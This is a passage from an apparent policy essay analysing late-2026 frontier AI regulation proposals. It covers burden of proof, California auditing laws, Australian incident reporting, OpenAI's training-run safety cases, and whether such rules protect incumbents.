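If the regulator has to prove danger, it stops only the systems with alarming results, so 70% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones reach the market. If the developer has to prove safety, only systems with reassuring results can be released, so 20% of unsafe systems and 65% of safe ones reach the market. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe systems, making the developer prove safety cuts the unsafe share of released systems from 42% to 24%. It also holds back another 30% of the safe systems, at least until their developers find better evidence.

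The burden of proof also affects which tests developers run. If the rules accept inconclusive evidence, a developer with private doubts has a reason to run tests that are unlikely to settle whether its model is safe. That strategy fails if the rules require reassuring evidence.

Anthropic has proposed versions of both approaches. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had drafted a federal bill. The bill would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). The threshold is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

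A court can enforce a threshold like this, but the government would probably need convincing evidence of a danger that the developer understands better than it does. As Neely points out, much would depend on the burden of proof and on what "imminent" means. A model that might help someone make a weapon a year later could be extremely dangerous without posing an imminent risk.

The principles Amodei proposed on 30 November are stronger. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would test every frontier developer's models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model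 or using it internally.

Outside testing makes it harder for a developer to choose which evidence to present, and blocking internal use would cover models that are never sold. Another of the principles comes close to an approval gate, because it would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei proposes no numbers for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. The agency would also have to decide whether an inconclusive safety test counts as an improvement.

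Supporting a law costs Anthropic much less than obeying it would, so outsiders can't learn much from the essay about how safe Anthropic's models are. The company's voluntary steps towards the principles are better evidence, though Diario TI notes that Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Congress had passed none of this by the start of December. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Under a ban, the regulator wouldn't need to distinguish safe developers of such systems from unsafe ones, but it would still have to determine which systems were too powerful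 to control.

### How California might check what developers write

SB 53 looks better suited to collecting information than to keeping unsafe systems off the market. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the law's reasoning. Acting too early could lock in poor rules, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Legislators can use the results to write better rules later.

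California still has to do the checking, and Ziosi et al. highlight several decisions it must make early, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also conclude that the state needs stronger evaluation capacity and more complete information about serious incidents.

The level of detail in safety documents matters most for screening, because nobody can check a promise to take safety seriously. Suppose California required specific claims, and a developer's documents contained 40 of them, four of which were false. An official who checked ten at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one claim were false, the chance would be 25%. Requiring specific claims can therefore make lying much easier to detect, but even with a 70% chance of detection, a lie that gained the developer $1.7 billion would remain profitable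 unless the penalty were at least about $2.4 billion.

California has begun to build a supply of outside checkers. SB 813, which creates a system of independent verification organisations, became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A second new law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But having qualified auditors available doesn't oblige developers to use them.

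Under California's recommendations of 18 November, the state would set baseline standards and require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the testers would give regulators their unredacted findings. This would prevent a developer from removing the worst results before officials saw them.

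The panel also considered who should choose the auditor. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The panel recommends that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those that aren't independent enough, and consider having officials assign the evaluations. State assignment would be a significant change from the regulatory markets proposed by Clark and Hadfield, who was one of the panel's four members. In those markets, developers would choose their own regulators.

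The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors too, but it also paid them from a central fund. In California, companies would still pay the auditors' fees. The panel suggests adding a surcharge to those fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. The surcharge would slightly discourage developers from buying more auditing than the law requires. A charge based on revenue would avoid that, and the state could use some of the money to have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

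The recommendations would also let officials shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey in the meantime. This power could limit the damage from an unsafe system after somebody noticed the danger, but it does less to screen developers because the state has to obtain the evidence first. Legislators still have to decide whether a developer that fails the independent tests can deploy anyway, and that decision will determine whether the tests become an approval gate.

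Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### Australia and the fear of reporting

Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate for frontier AI and create a regulator to enforce the rules. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says the proposed rules would require companies to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, publish frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and follow updated standards. The government promises "significant penalties" but hasn't decided how large they will be, which companies the law will cover, or whether directors could be personally liable.

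On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare break-in, all of which it has accepted. One is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. A parliamentary committee had recommended limiting how officials can use such reports against the companies that submit them.

These protections can change whether a developer reports a break-in. Suppose the developer would be fined $10 million if it reports the break-in, or $30 million if it hides it and is caught, which has a 20% chance of happening. Hiding it costs $6 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. If the government doesn't fine companies for what they report, reporting becomes cheaper than hiding. Searching old logs also becomes less risky, because the developer can report what it finds without being fined.

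The committee's proposal applies to information that companies disclose voluntarily. Once the law makes reporting compulsory, the protection would have to cover compulsory reports too, or it would apply to very little. It also shouldn't cover false reports, since a developer could then gain protection by filing a misleading account early.

### OpenAI's own gate

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before a developer continues a frontier training run. The requirement would apply well before a release decision, while engineers can still change the model. Stopping a run can also be expensive, so a failed safety case would have real consequences for its writers.

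OpenAI has described its internal procedure for reviewing training runs, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, separately estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond before the case goes to the senior leaders who can veto the run. The company keeps tamper-proof records of the agents' activity, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

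The dissent report is a good answer to the worry that people who argue that a model is safe stop looking for danger. The critic has inside knowledge that an outside reviewer might take months to gain. But the critic, the training team and the leaders with vetoes all work for a company that profits from finishing the model. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the safety case, though under this procedure an auditor couldn't stop the training run.

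By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process. The company says its new requirements slow releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. This is evidence that internal review can affect releases. But a regulator can't assume that another company's managers would make the same decision, or that OpenAI's would make it again if a competitor were about to overtake them.

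On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each capability threshold. The proposal would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

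A developer that measures its own model could avoid submitting any evidence about safeguards by reporting a score just below the threshold. To prevent this, an independent body would need to measure every developer's models on the same hidden text. OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Rules that are expensive to follow can help the companies that already dominate the market. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes this objection to Amodei's proposals in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that frontier companies can afford large legal teams and will help write rules that keep competitors out. He also thinks Amodei has given too little thought to controlling the officials who could shut down a company's AI.

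The usual reply is that these rules exempt small companies. Lehane wants federal requirements to cover the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, not start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. Amodei would also limit his proposed requirements to frontier companies. RAISE's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a new company with ten employees doesn't have to write any documentation under them.

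The exemption protects start-ups better than it protects companies that have just grown past the threshold. A $50 million safety case would cost 10% of annual revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue, but about 0.1% for Anthropic. A firm just below the threshold might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger rival that already has a compliance department. The state could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

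Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A company with billions from investors could train a frontier model before it had many customers. California partly addresses this problem by requiring every frontier developer to report critical incidents, whatever its revenue. A threshold based on capabilities would be more accurate, but somebody would have to test a model to know whether the law covered it.

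The current laws probably do little to protect incumbents. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to publish a framework, and a $1 million fine won't keep it out of the market. Le Pogam's objection applies more strongly to compulsory testing and approval, which are also the measures most likely to deter unsafe developers. A test with a fixed price and a published standard would be harder for incumbents to use against rivals than a requirement for ever longer documents.

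Neely also worries, reasonably, about who writes the rules, observing that companies tend to propose standards they can already meet. OpenAI has supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but a careless company would be as willing as a careful one to support laws that cost so little to comply with. When companies opposed parts of SB 53, legislators removed the audits, which made compliance easier for the largest developers too. Legislators who ask frontier companies for technical advice could ask those companies' smaller competitors to comment on it, and let someone else choose the thresholds.
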